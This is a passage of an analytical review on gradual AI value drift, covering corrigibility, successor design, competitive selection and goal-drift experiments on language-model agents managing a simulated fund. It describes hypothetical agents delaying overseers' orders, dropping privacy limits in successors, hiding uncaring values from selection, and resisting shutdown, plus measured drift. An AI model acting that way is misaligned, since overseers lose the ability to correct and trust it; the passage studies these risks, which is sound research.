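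A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. Tětek and colleagues prove that mistaken beliefs about the world also cause no growing loss in a perfect optimizer. In one of their examples, an agent chooses repeatedly between a safe action and one that has a 2 per cent chance of ending all future utility each time it is taken. The agent thinks that both carry a 1 per cent risk, so it may keep choosing the dangerous one. If it does, it loses on average about two-thirds of the utility it could have had. The reassuring result for slightly wrong values also assumes that the error is small in every possible situation, including those the designers never thought of.

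### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim every imperfect agent would do so badly. To show that their limit is nearly exact, they describe an agent that behaves perfectly up to a certain step and then does the worst possible thing forever. With the numbers in the table, it behaves perfectly for 917 steps, and its expected loss rises during that time only because the disaster is getting closer. An observer would see no gradual decline in its behavior, so it is a poor example of gradual corruption.

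However, it is easy to construct a gradual example. Suppose the agent wastes 0.00005 of the available utility at the first step, and this waste grows by 0.5% per step. Its total loss, evaluated from step 1, is just under 0.01, so it still qualifies as an ε-optimizer, even though it wastes all of the available utility from shortly before step 2,000 onward.

Both agents meet the condition because of discounting. At γ = 0.99, utility at step 918 counts about one ten-thousandth as much as utility at step 1, so the agent has almost no reason to prevent a disaster that late. If γ were 0.999 and ε stayed the same, the limit would take about 11,500 steps to reach its maximum. With a fixed period and no discounting, the same proof would show that the average loss stays within ε throughout, but it would be much harder to build an agent whose mistakes added up to so little.

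Designers might care a great deal about the distant future and use discounting only because they can't compute it. Tětek and colleagues think this is likely. Their result should worry designers most in this case, because the agent would care least about the period in which the guarantee no longer holds.

The limit also applies to an average over what might happen. An agent could ruin nearly everything right after an observation that had about a one in 10,000 chance of occurring, and still count as an ε-optimizer.

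The theorem is also limited because it measures results rather than values. A later version of the agent might collect less utility because its values have changed, or because it has kept the same values but become less competent. Tětek and colleagues treat the loss as a stand-in for misalignment, but the mathematics is the same in both cases.

The theorem also relies on Everitt and colleagues' assumption that the agent can modify itself almost without limit. Real systems have much less freedom, although over a long period they might modify themselves a lot indirectly, for instance by influencing their operators. Tětek and colleagues suspect that more realistic models would give similar results in the long run, but they say this intuition needs checking.

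The model's most important omission for the gradual argument is outside correction, since nobody checks the agent again after step 1. If overseers could establish at step 500 that the current agent was within ε of the best, the limit would start again from 0.01. The theorem is therefore a good argument against relying on a single check at the beginning, but a much weaker argument that drift will defeat overseers who keep checking.

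### Christiano's basin of attraction

In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that the right sort of agent would help with this checking. He calls such an agent *corrigible*, using the word broadly to mean that it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control of it.

An agent generally wants to build other agents that share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted copy of its overseer's, the distortion will probably persist, and it may get worse if each new agent is also a poor copy. A corrigible agent instead wants the agents it builds to share the *overseer's* preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Each new agent should then be a little closer to what the overseer wants,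 and should have the same reason to keep improving the approximation.

Christiano calls the region in which this happens a *basin of attraction*. In mathematics, the term means all the starting points from which a changing system ends up in the same place, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere inside it. Christiano compares a series of corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who is in far less danger than someone on a balance beam. Developers would only need to start close enough, and would not have to get human values exactly right.

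He applies this to gradual drift. He accepts that AI systems' values may drift as developers combine the systems into more powerful ones, but he expects the combined systems to keep correcting the drift unless it is large enough to disrupt their corrigibility. Developers could then concentrate on a few distinct failures instead of worrying about every slight change. If he is right, the third premise of the gradual argument is false for systems of this kind.

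In the toy model, the basin's edge would be the distance beyond which correction stops. An agent that corrects a tenth of its deviation at each step, and whose random changes follow a bell curve, is more than 5 units from its starting point about 3 per cent of the time, and more than 10 units away in only about one step in 75,000. An edge at 10 units would probably contain the agent for a very long time, but an edge at 5 would not. The existence of a basin is therefore not very reassuring without some idea of how wide it is compared with the agent's changes.

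Why an agent is corrigible also matters. An agent might accept correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals and thinks correction will serve them. Christiano considers this fragile, since even a slight difference in goals could make the agent and the overseer adversaries. He prefers an agent that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including that it switch off when someone presses the off button, whether or not it agrees that this is a good idea.

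Such preferences should also be fairly easy to predict. An agent needs only a rough understanding of human psychology to know that people would object to being misled, even if it predicts their views on art or justice badly. Christiano expects more capable agents to find this even easier. But he doesn't claim to have proved that the basin exists, and he grants that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin. If an agent learns to be corrigible through training, what it learned might also fail in an unfamiliar situation, and its corrigibility would not protect anyone against that.

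Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, also expects nearly corrigible systems to help their creators make them more corrigible. But he doubts that corrigibility will emerge by itself from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences, and he proposes making corrigibility the system's only goal. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* criticizes the idea of such a basin and treats both his strategy and Christiano's as relying on it.

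That picture can mislead because it assumes that a small change to a mind has only a small effect on its corrigibility. One altered belief about who counts as the overseer could have a very large effect. Some systems might also be almost corrigible but impossible to make fully so through any series of small adjustments, because the remaining fault lies in their basic design. Their developers would have to start again with a different kind of system, even though the existing one behaved nearly as they wanted.

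*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more formal argument for stability. It proposes a small set of safety values and considers agents that can create further agents. If the agents learn each value to within a mean squared error of ε, and their planning is within ε of the best, the probability that they violate any of the safety requirements remains bounded. This result is more hopeful than the one Tětek and colleagues reached for imperfect planners. But the guarantee discounts the future, as their model does, so failures in the distant future may count for very little.

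### Deferring to what people would want

Corrigibility is related to the broader idea that an agent has less room to drift if its aim refers to people outside it. Suppose one version of the epidemic planner has its own fixed list of values, with a certain weight on health and another on consent. If the weight on consent drops without the planner noticing, it has no reason under the new list to restore the old weight. It now has a reason to defend the new weights, because those are the values it has.

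Another version of the agent tries, at each moment, to do what the public would want after thinking carefully. It could get slightly worse at predicting this, but unless it became very bad at judging what people want, it would still predict that they want its predictions to be accurate. It would therefore have a reason to look for mistakes and fix them.

The planner could also acquire a small additional motive, such as a liking for quick decisions. As long as this motive was weak, the planner's main aim would give it a reason to find and remove the motive, since people wouldn't want the planner to have it. Or the planner could stop caring what people want. That would be a bigger and probably more abrupt change than a slight shift in weights, so overseers would have a better chance of detecting it.

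*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that concludes it should turn the universe into paperclips. An AI with a fixed goal would resist correction, but one that was trying to discover what people want would ask them first and change its plan when they objected. If they decided to reprogram it, it would accept that it was probably flawed.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that an AI uncertain about what people want may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly. For instance, the AI might consider several theories of what people want, all of them false. More evidence could then make it very confident in the least bad one, and it would see no point in letting people overrule it. Too much uncertainty may also make the AI so hesitant that it does its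 job poorly.

Christiano similarly worries about an agent that tries to infer its overseer's values. If the agent's method of inference differs even slightly from how the overseer would reach conclusions on reflection, the two may become adversaries. Deference is much safer if the agent also takes people's actual objections seriously, instead of only predicting what they would say if they were wiser.

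### When the wish to be corrected drifts

An agent's willingness to accept correction can weaken like any other value. Suppose the epidemic planner has always let ministers overrule it. During one outbreak, a frightened minister suspends a vaccination programme, then restores it a week later and apologises. The planner concludes that people would want it to delay such orders briefly, in case the minister is panicking. After a few more outbreaks, it delays any order that it estimates would cause many deaths. These are likely to include the orders that ministers most need it to obey, since ministers will want to stop the planner when they disagree with its estimates.

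The toy model can include this by letting the correction weaken over time. Suppose the correction begins by removing a tenth of the deviation per step, and this fraction shrinks by 1 per cent at every step. With a steady push of 0.1, the values are only about 2 units from the start after 100 steps, compared with 1 unit under constant correction and 10 under none. After 500 steps, they are more than 20 units away and moving almost as fast as they would without correction, so the early results would make the system look safer than it is.

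Christiano could reply that an agent whose wish for correction has weakened still wants to be corrected to some extent. If the planner's overseers asked whether it had become less willing to obey, it would probably tell them, and it would let them repair the fault. This seems right if the planner recognises the change as a fault. It is much less likely to report a change that it regards as a better understanding of what its overseers want, which is how each of its exceptions began. The overseers would have to find the exceptions themselves, for example by giving unwelcome orders in a drill and timing the planner's response.

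Replacing an agent that has drifted may not correct the drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), AI agents that resisted pressure on their own often continued the drift they found in a weaker agent's record instead of correcting it.

### When people's wishes move

Correction brings an agent back to some reference point, which in Christiano's account is what people want. If their wishes change, an agent that defers to them perfectly will change as well. Suppose their wishes move by 0.1 units per step, and the agent closes a tenth of the gap each time. The gap never exceeds 1 unit, but after 100 steps their wishes have moved 10 units and the agent has moved about 9.

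When people's values change, an agent's values should often change with them. Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that technology, science and social development have repeatedly changed people's understanding of their own needs and values. They distinguish an AI that has harmful goals when it takes over from one that has good goals at that point but can't correct them later. For instance, rapid growth managed by the second kind of AI might cause severe climate change, and the AI might resist when people wanted to change its objective. In this case value lock-in, where nobody can change the AI's values any more, would be dangerous even if those values had once been right.

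Growiec and Prettner give each route to disaster its own probability. One of their illustrations assumes a 50 per cent chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, and a 50 per cent chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. If there is also a 50 per cent chance that its goals are bad from the outset, the first route has a probability of 12.5 per cent. If its goals are good, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it can't correct them, the later route adds 6.25 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a delayed failure can add substantial risk even when an immediate one is more likely.

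An agent that follows people's wishes can still drift if it also influences those people. Suppose that at each step the steady push of 0.1 acts on the agent, the agent moves a tenth of the way towards the people, and they move a tenth of the way towards the agent. The gap between them settles at 0.5, half of what it would be if the people stayed where they were. But after 100 steps, both are about 5 units from where they started and still moving. Someone who measured only the gap would wrongly conclude that the correction was working unusually well.

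The epidemic planner can influence people much more directly. Its final plan relies on a forecast that they will be content afterwards, which is correct because the vaccine makes them content. A planner that deferred only to people's future wishes would find nothing wrong with this. It would do better to ask people what they want before doing anything that could change their answer.

That rule would stop a single drastic step such as the vaccine, but it might not stop a series of small ones, because each step could alter people's wishes so that they approve the next. The overseers could record what people wanted in the planner's first year and compare its decisions with that record too. A growing difference might be moral progress, but it would give them a reason to investigate the cause.

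## Successors and competition: why drift may run in one direction

A slight but steady push on an agent's values eventually outweighs much larger random changes, so the argument from gradual corruption is considerably stronger if something gives drift a direction. That direction might come from how AI systems design their successors, or from competition, which affects which systems get copied.

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates these two effects. Give each AI system a score *z* for how much it cares about people, and let *w* be the number of successors it leaves. From one generation to the next, the average score changes by

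Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

A bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and is negative if systems that care about people tend to leave fewer successors. In the second term, Δz is the difference between a system's score and its successors' average score, and systems with more successors get more weight.

Suppose half of the systems score 1 and leave one successor each on average, while the other half score 0 and leave 1.1. If every successor is an exact copy, so that none cares less than its predecessor, the average score still falls from 0.5 to about 0.476 in one generation, and to less than 0.01 after 50. If instead all systems leave equally many successors, but each successor cares 1 per cent less than its predecessor, the average after 50 generations is about 0.30.

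### What survives a series of redesigns

*Value drift threat models*, the LessWrong post about AI systems that build their own successors, is about the second term. It describes a mind as a bundle of separate desires, or "shards", activated by different situations. In the post, developers train a very capable system with a thousand such desires, and by luck, one of them is exactly the concern for people that they wanted. The author doubts that this concern would last.

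Traits such as building tools, thinking about one's own thinking and gaining power help with almost any goal. A successor without them would do badly at most tasks, so they survive each redesign. Concern for people isn't preserved in this way. Each system builds its own idea of what caring about people means into the next one, and once the systems are powerful enough, nothing outside them reliably corrects changes to that idea. After many redesigns, only the generally useful traits are left. This is the instrumental convergence thesis applied to a line of agents. A single agent may seek power only because power serves its goals, but its distant successors may still seek power after those goals are gone.

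An agent designing a successor may also act on different desires from those that guide its ordinary work. The author observes that people who love fun often leave it out when they write moral philosophy, because they have to justify each thought and make it clear to others. A system specifying a successor might similarly include only the values it can easily put into words. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* describes acting from habit and reasoning about one's goals as different kinds of thinking, and says that switching between them dramatically changes the behaviour of humans and animals. Omitting a value from a successor's design may be permanent, whereas someone who neglects a value in one everyday decision can make up for it in the next.

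The author also suspects that a few desires have most of the influence. The wish to avoid death, for example, has far more influence than an impulse to eat cake. Suppose the second-strongest of the thousand desires has half the influence of the strongest, the third has a third, and so on. The strongest 24 would then have more influence than the other 976 combined. If the agent designed its successor to satisfy those 24, it would have little reason to pass on the rest.

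Some values may depend on a way of thinking that greater intelligence replaces. A teacher's patience, for example, might depend partly on knowing what it is like to be confused. The author expects that he would lose many of his values in a sudden leap to superintelligence, unless whoever arranged it took care to preserve them. An agent with an explicit utility function would have less trouble keeping its values, since it could pass the function on unchanged.

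A system that noticed its values drifting might stop the drift. But it might also notice too late, like an addict who wants to give up heroin and can't.

### One value through three successors

Suppose the first version of the epidemic planner respects people's privacy in many small ways. It opens someone's medical records only when it has to, asks only the questions it needs to, and deletes names as soon as it can. When it designs the second version, it has to write down what it wants, and it writes that no unauthorised person may see anyone's medical records. This rule is correct, but it leaves out the planner's own reluctance to look, which it had never needed to put into words.

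The second version guards the records well but also reads all of them, since it isn't a person and reading them improves its forecasts. The rule about records is one of several hundred things it cares about, and a few of the others, such as preventing deaths, matter to it far more. It therefore designs a third version that follows the rule only when the rule doesn't conflict with its other goals.

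The third version is much more intelligent and can work out almost anyone's health from what they buy and how they walk. It no longer needs medical records, so a rule about them seems to protect nothing, and it leaves the rule out of the fourth version. The fourth version knows nearly everything about everybody and has no reason to think it shouldn't. Each version has also been better than the last at collecting information, because information helped with everything else it wanted.

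The first planner didn't have to rely on a written rule. It could have trained its successor on records of its own conduct, or run the two side by side for a year and looked for differences. An agent that cares about privacy and knows how values get lost has good reason to take such precautions. The mechanisms in the post are therefore most dangerous for an agent that can design a successor but can't yet check one properly, and nobody knows how long AI systems would stay at that stage.

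Patients could also object. As long as people decide whether the next version goes into service, they put outside pressure on the system to care about them, or at least to act as if it does. The first mechanism operates freely only after people have lost that power, so it can't explain how they lost it.

The post offers arguments for all of this but no measurements. Its author wouldn't be surprised if these particular failures never happened. Experiments on agents that update themselves have only begun to test the general idea.

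### Systems with many goals

An agent's goals may change even if it never builds a successor. Seth Herd argues in *The alignment stability problem* that developers will probably build agents that keep learning after people start using them, and that this learning will change how the agents understand their goals. His standard example is a machine meant to make diamonds. As it learns more physics, its idea of what counts as a diamond may change, and its behaviour will change too, even if it never decides to want something else.

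A sufficiently intelligent agent with one coherent goal would try to protect it. But people want many things, so a system that serves them may have to balance many goals. Herd thinks such a system could end up with only one of them after enough reflection and self-modification. This doesn't happen to humans. For example, people who wanted to help others when they were religious usually still want to after losing their religion, and change only their beliefs about how to do it. But Herd notes that humans have limited intelligence and limited ability to change themselves.

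That is some evidence that a mind with several goals can be stable. But it covers only a human lifetime. People's concern for others may also last partly because making someone happy keeps feeling good, and giving a machine similar rewards could have bad side effects, such as a universe full of simulated happy humans.

The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that an agent will act on its strongest desires to prevent other desires from displacing them. Herd thinks this is a strong argument about sudden changes, but he doesn't think it rules out slow drift over years or centuries, or shows that a system would keep several goals in balance. An agent that protects its strong desires this way might even lose its weak ones faster.

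In a note from September 2024, Herd expects developers to avoid the problem by building systems that follow instructions, so that people can notice changes and correct them. This is close to Christiano's idea of corrigibility. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* explains why Herd later became less confident that such systems would be easy to build. He also became more confident that developers would try. Even if they succeed, he sees another serious danger in rival groups of people each controlling AI systems that can improve themselves.

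### Losing to those who want less

Competition can change a population's values even if every member keeps its own, as in the scenarios Bostrom calls "whimpers". In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he examined what might remain of the things people value if agents that spend everything on surviving, reproducing and competing crowded out the others.

In one of his scenarios, people have copied their minds into computers and can separate the parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An uploaded person finds it cheaper to hire a specialist for arithmetic, then for putting thoughts into words, and eventually for making decisions about their life. Those who insist on doing these things themselves lose ground to more efficient competitors. The result could be an economy that goes on producing complicated and intelligent structures but has no conscious beings to benefit from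 them.

In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but no longer do anything they enjoy. Humour, love, games and art helped our ancestors survive and have children, or came from traits that did, but they may not help in the future. Competition might instead favour "non-stop high-intensity drudgery" that improves some measure of output in the eighth decimal place. Bostrom presents both scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts.

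Even a small disadvantage can be enough. Suppose one group reinvests all its returns and grows by 5 per cent a year, while another spends a tenth of its returns on music and grows by 4.5 per cent. If they start out equal, the second group has 38 per cent of their combined wealth after a century and less than 1 per cent after a thousand years.

They would still be far richer than when they started, and it isn't obvious why they should mind that others are richer still. But growth can't continue forever. If the two groups are competing for a fixed stock of resources, the musicians may end up with less than 1 per cent of it, and they will keep even that only if their neighbours respect their property.

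The musicians could also postpone the music. If they reinvested everything for a thousand years, they would grow as fast as their competitors, so selection would not work against them, however much they cared about music. But they would have to keep wanting music for a thousand years without having any, and in that time they might come to want growth for its own sake, as people sometimes do with money.

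Bostrom's remedy is a *singleton*, a single authority at the highest level that can solve the main coordination problems and prevent threats to its own position. It might be a world government, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everybody shares and that enforces itself. It could tax agents that spend everything on growth and support those that don't, so that living well would no longer be a disadvantage. A smaller group could do this among its own members, but it would grow more slowly than everyone outside it. The authority must therefore cover every significant competitor, and it must be in place before the least scrupulous ones are too strong to control.

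Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, would stop competition from eroding values by concentrating power in one agent. That power would make drift from any other cause dangerous, because no rivals would remain to resist the agent if its values went wrong. A singleton could allow much variety and disagreement within it, and would probably be safer if it did, but it could not let anyone replace it by force.

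### The race to the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, had already given a precise version of the argument, about settlers spreading between the stars. A colony grows at a star and then sends out small craft, which he calls seeds, to found new colonies. Whoever arrives first keeps the star. In slightly simplified form, the average number of seeds from one colony that survive the journey is

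G = R / (C × A)

*R* stands for the resources the colony has available when it launches, *C* for the resources one seed requires, and *A* for the number of seeds that must leave for one to arrive. If each generation takes time *T* and covers distance *x*, the settlers advance at speed *x*/*T*. The settlers at the front of the wave are those who make *x*/*T* as large as possible while keeping *G* at 1 or more, because anyone slower has fallen behind. *G* is normally exactly 1 there, because if it were higher, the settlers could have left a little earlier and still replaced themselves.

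This leaves nothing for other purposes. Suppose a colony at the front has the resources to launch 1,000 seeds, and one in 1,000 arrives. If its people spend a tenth of their resources on a concert hall, they launch 900 seeds, and *G* falls to 0.9. If every later generation does the same, then after 100 generations only about one colony will remain for every 38,000 at the start. They could avoid this by waiting at each star until they had the resources to launch the missing seeds, but then they would fall behind colonies that didn't wait.

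Hanson's result holds only if settlers differ in their values or can change them, colonies act independently, and the race goes on for long enough. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that such a set of assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He writes that a strong central government could prevent the race by ensuring that nearly all settlers had the same personality and kept it. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later, better-equipped expeditions can overrun settlers who break the rules, but once progress slows, nobody can catch the leaders. Like Bostrom, Hanson therefore thinks that coordination has to come early.

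Bostrom and Hanson seem to disagree about how bad failure would be. Hanson expects the settlers to lead hard lives without luxuries, as most wild animals do and most humans once did, but he thinks they could still find value, nobility and happiness in them. If he is right, the race wouldn't produce Bostrom's empty economy. Settlers who stopped to build concert halls might also survive, because in Hanson's model invading a well-established colony usually uses more resources than it gains. Long-range weapons might change this.

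The model also requires many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compares the model with a plan to send settlers directly to very distant places, which involves few generations and so gives selection fewer opportunities to change the settlers' traits. Similarly, if a company builds three generations of AI planners in 15 years, selection alone can't change them much unless the differences between rival systems are very large.

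### Selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that once AI systems develop their own replacements, they could make thousands of modifications in an hour and go through millions of generations within a human lifetime. Price's equation applies to these systems as well as to animals, because it doesn't refer to genes.

He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems seem likely to meet all three. Different users want different systems, developers reuse code, data and designs that worked, and customers buy more of some products than of others.

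In Hendrycks's main example, companies give their AI agents goals and limits on how to pursue them. A cautious company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less cautious one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better in general, even if it rarely uses the extra ones. Rivals then copy this approach or lose business. He expects selection to favour deception, power-seeking and resistance to being switched off for similar reasons. For example, a system that has become essential to a company's daily work is more likely to be running in ten years than one that is easy to switch off.

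But having more options isn't always an advantage. A company may refuse to give its bank details to an agent that would break the law whenever doing so was advantageous, but give them to one that never would, so the law-abiding agent has opportunities that the other lacks. Hendrycks's example works best where customers can't tell the two agents apart, or where the harm falls on someone else.

Hendrycks points to the history of AI as evidence that competition is already eroding safety. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Its successors learned for themselves, worked much better and were far harder to understand. Developers clearly gave up one useful safety property for performance. This loss makes worse values harder to detect, but it is not evidence that the later systems had worse values.

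Hendrycks also uses "selfish" in a broad sense. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, an AI system that automates a task and leaves many people without jobs has behaved selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. That definition would also cover a power loom, which has no goals. Such systems could do a great deal of damage by spreading, but if they have no goals, their spread is not a change in anyone's values. The gradual argument depends on the narrower claim that selection will favour agents whose goals conflict with ours. The paper concludes only that evolution could make the most influential AI systems selfish, but in slides with the same title, Hendrycks (2024) claims that advanced AI systems will be selfish.

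### Breeding instead of wild selection

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that Lewontin's three conditions alone tell us little about what selection will produce, using examples such as wolves and spaniels, which both meet them. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from having puppies, often by killing them. Boudry and Friederich thought domestication was a better comparison for AI than life in the wild because, when they wrote, people fully controlled which systems were developed and brought to market.

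Selecting AI systems as breeders select dogs doesn't guarantee safety, because the result depends largely on what the selector wants. Some breeders want fighting dogs, and an army might select the most lethal AI system it could find. But competition can reward safety if customers want it. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security and contributed to its bankruptcy.

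Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems have a much wider range of uses than aircraft and are harder to understand, but they point out that breeders also worked for centuries without knowing anything about DNA. Breeders sometimes produced a poisonous potato, but they could identify it by its effects on whoever ate it. An AI system's faults may take much longer to appear, or may appear only once it has enough power to act on them.

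People can select only on what they can see. In the earlier example, the uncaring systems left 1.1 successors each and the caring ones left 1. If overseers prevent a fifth of the uncaring systems' successors from being built, that 1.1 falls to 0.88, and the caring systems come to outnumber them. But suppose half of the uncaring systems look exactly like caring ones, so the overseers leave them alone. After 50 generations, these make up about 98 per cent of the population, and nearly all the recognisably uncaring systems have gone. This is the worry behind Clymer and colleagues' Alignment Drift Hypothesis.

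Boudry and Friederich think that such arguments tend to be circular. A system that hides its selfishness to be selected must already be selfish, which leaves the origin of that selfishness unexplained. They also know of no good reason to expect systems to become a little more selfish in each generation without their designers noticing and selecting against it.

The first objection is a good one against deliberate deception, but deception can also arise without intent. A cuckoo's egg looks like its host's eggs, though no cuckoo planned this, and Hendrycks describes a similar process in AI. Developers reward systems for answers that people believe to be true. If a system knows more than the people judging it, this can favour answers that merely sound right, even if the system has no secret aim to begin with. Neither side settles whether the same process could produce dangerous goals rather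 than just flattery.

### When agents can see it coming

Like their opponents, Boudry and Friederich expect that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power, the survivors would seek dominance and resist being switched off. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. But they add that highly intelligent systems might not leave their own development to chance, and could choose which traits to keep far more skillfully than any breeder.

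Foresight of this kind would work well against the successor mechanisms, where an agent loses its values through carelessness, but it helps less against competitors. An agent that preserves its values perfectly can still lose its influence to agents with different values, as the musicians did.

Competition may even give an agent a reason to change its own values, as the offer did for Gandhi in the thought experiment. An agent that became slightly less scrupulous might win twice as much business and could then do more for the values it had left.

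Suppose two groups of countries each have an epidemic planner, and both planners want to go on consulting the public. If only one stops, it will deliver its vaccines six weeks earlier, and other countries will hire it instead of its rival. Both can foresee that they will end up consulting nobody, and both would prefer to prevent this, but either would lose work to the other if it alone kept consulting. They need an agreement that each can check the other is keeping. Each could find out quite easily whether the other had held a consultation, though it would find the other's values very hard to check.

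## What has been measured within a single long task

An AI agent's values are hard to check, so experimenters give the agent a goal and measure how far its behaviour moves away from that goal as it works. They call this movement *goal drift*. A change in the agent's values could cause goal drift, but so could several other things.

The agents in these experiments consist of a language model and a program that runs it. Training sets the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any text, and they stay fixed while the agent works. The *context*, which is all the text the program gives the model at each step, changes. It begins with a system prompt, where the operator describes the job, and grows as the program adds messages, results and the model's own earlier replies. Apart from chance, any drift within one task must come from this accumulated text. Giving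 the same model a fresh context would restore the original behaviour.

### A simulated fund manager

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) ran the first detailed experiment of this kind. They put a language model in charge of a fictional investment fund and told it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing one quarter, the agent received a budget and a list of shares. The polluting companies grew much faster than the clean ones, by 11 per cent a quarter against less than 2 per cent in one example, so the agent couldn't serve both goals.

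Over 30 steps, the agent also received news and emails that favoured the other goal. An agent minimising emissions might hear from a pension fund that low returns were hurting its pensioners. Nobody told the agent to change its goal, and occasional messages from the fund's management showed that somebody was available to give new instructions if necessary. Once the agent began to drift, it received articles praising its new strategy.

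Arike and colleagues calculated a drift score by comparing each run with one in which the agent faced no pressure. If the agent put 80 per cent of its available budget into shares that suited its goal without pressure, but only 60 per cent under pressure, its score would be 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means the agent didn't move away from its goal, and 1 is the maximum. They ran each version with 20 different random selections of messages and averaged the results.

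All four models tested, two Claude models from Anthropic and two GPT models from OpenAI, drifted when the system prompt simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most when the goal was profit, scoring above 0.9.

The drift nearly disappeared when a stronger prompt made profit the agent's "one and only goal" and instructed it to ignore emissions completely, or the reverse. The weaker prompt had left open whether an agent seeking profit could also care about pollution, and a human fund manager might well have assumed that it could. Some of the agents that appeared to drift may have been following their instructions as they understood them. Arike and colleagues also found that messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's wish to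 be helpful, which suggests that its training was still shaping its choices.

### When a means should give way to its end

The same simulation can test for early signs of intrinsification, in which an agent comes to value a means for its own sake. Arike and colleagues told the agent that its real goal was to minimise emissions, but that it should first maximise profit until the fund held $5 billion, so that it could make large environmental investments. The agent then had to notice that it had reached the target, invest only in clean companies and sell its shares in polluting ones.

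Most of the models did much worse on this, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for its purchases in 240 runs. Some of those runs began with 64 steps of pursuing profit and more than 90,000 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models process. But in the hardest version, it sometimes kept a few shares it should have sold.

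The agents were generally better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones. When it was not under pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no polluting shares after the switch, but it kept more of the old ones the longer it had spent pursuing profit. An agent that had come to value profit for its own sake would presumably have bought profitable shares with its new money too, so this looks more like neglect than a new goal.

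To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the entire profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions could explain only a little of it. Separately, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random replies. An agent can't learn to value profit from random strings, so it was most likely copying the pattern of its earlier replies. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations between this effect and the original drift were not statistically significant.

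At the end of the hardest test, the researchers also asked each agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini named something close to profit in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These answers are perhaps the best evidence in the experiment that an agent had adopted a new goal. But a model that copies the pattern in its context may also copy it when asked about its goals.

### Newer models and inherited drift

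In 2026, Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*, again pressuring them to care about the environment when their goal was profit. Over 30 steps, the newer models all showed no drift or almost none. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted as before.

Their score measures the agent's investments at each step rather than everything it has bought so far, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero. The score is

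0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B

where *S* is the amount in shares that suit the goal, *M* is the amount in shares that don't, and *B* is the total budget. An agent that invests everything correctly scores 0, and one that invests everything wrongly scores 1. If an agent puts 80 per cent of the budget into the right shares and leaves the rest unspent, it scores 0.1, although it hasn't bought a single wrong share. The score therefore also counts some failures that have nothing to do with the other goal.

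Menon and colleagues next took one record in which GPT-4o mini had run the fund for 30 steps and drifted away from profit, and had each model continue it for ten more steps. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to it.

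The models also continued from a record in which GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps. This time only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps, which made it the only model to resist inherited drift in every version of the fund test. Most of the others invested new money correctly but, much like the earlier models, didn't sell the old shares.

In another test, each model continued its own record. After it had pursued profit for 15 steps, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt at the top of the context to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently went on pursuing profit. Qwen3-235B seems to have had no particular attachment to profit, because it had given up the same goal when it took over GPT-4o mini's record. In both cases it continued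 what the record contained, so its persistence here does not seem to be the goal preservation that Omohundro expected of advanced agents.

Unclear wording explains some of the remaining drift. The original prompt didn't explicitly tell the agent to count the shares it already held as part of its budget. GPT-5 mini failed to return fully to its goal with this prompt, but returned to it fully and consistently once Menon and colleagues made the requirement explicit. The change made little difference to most of the other models. Menon and colleagues add that an agent might resolve an ambiguity in favour of something it already prefers, and their experiment can't distinguish this from honest confusion.

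### Ordering a hospital queue

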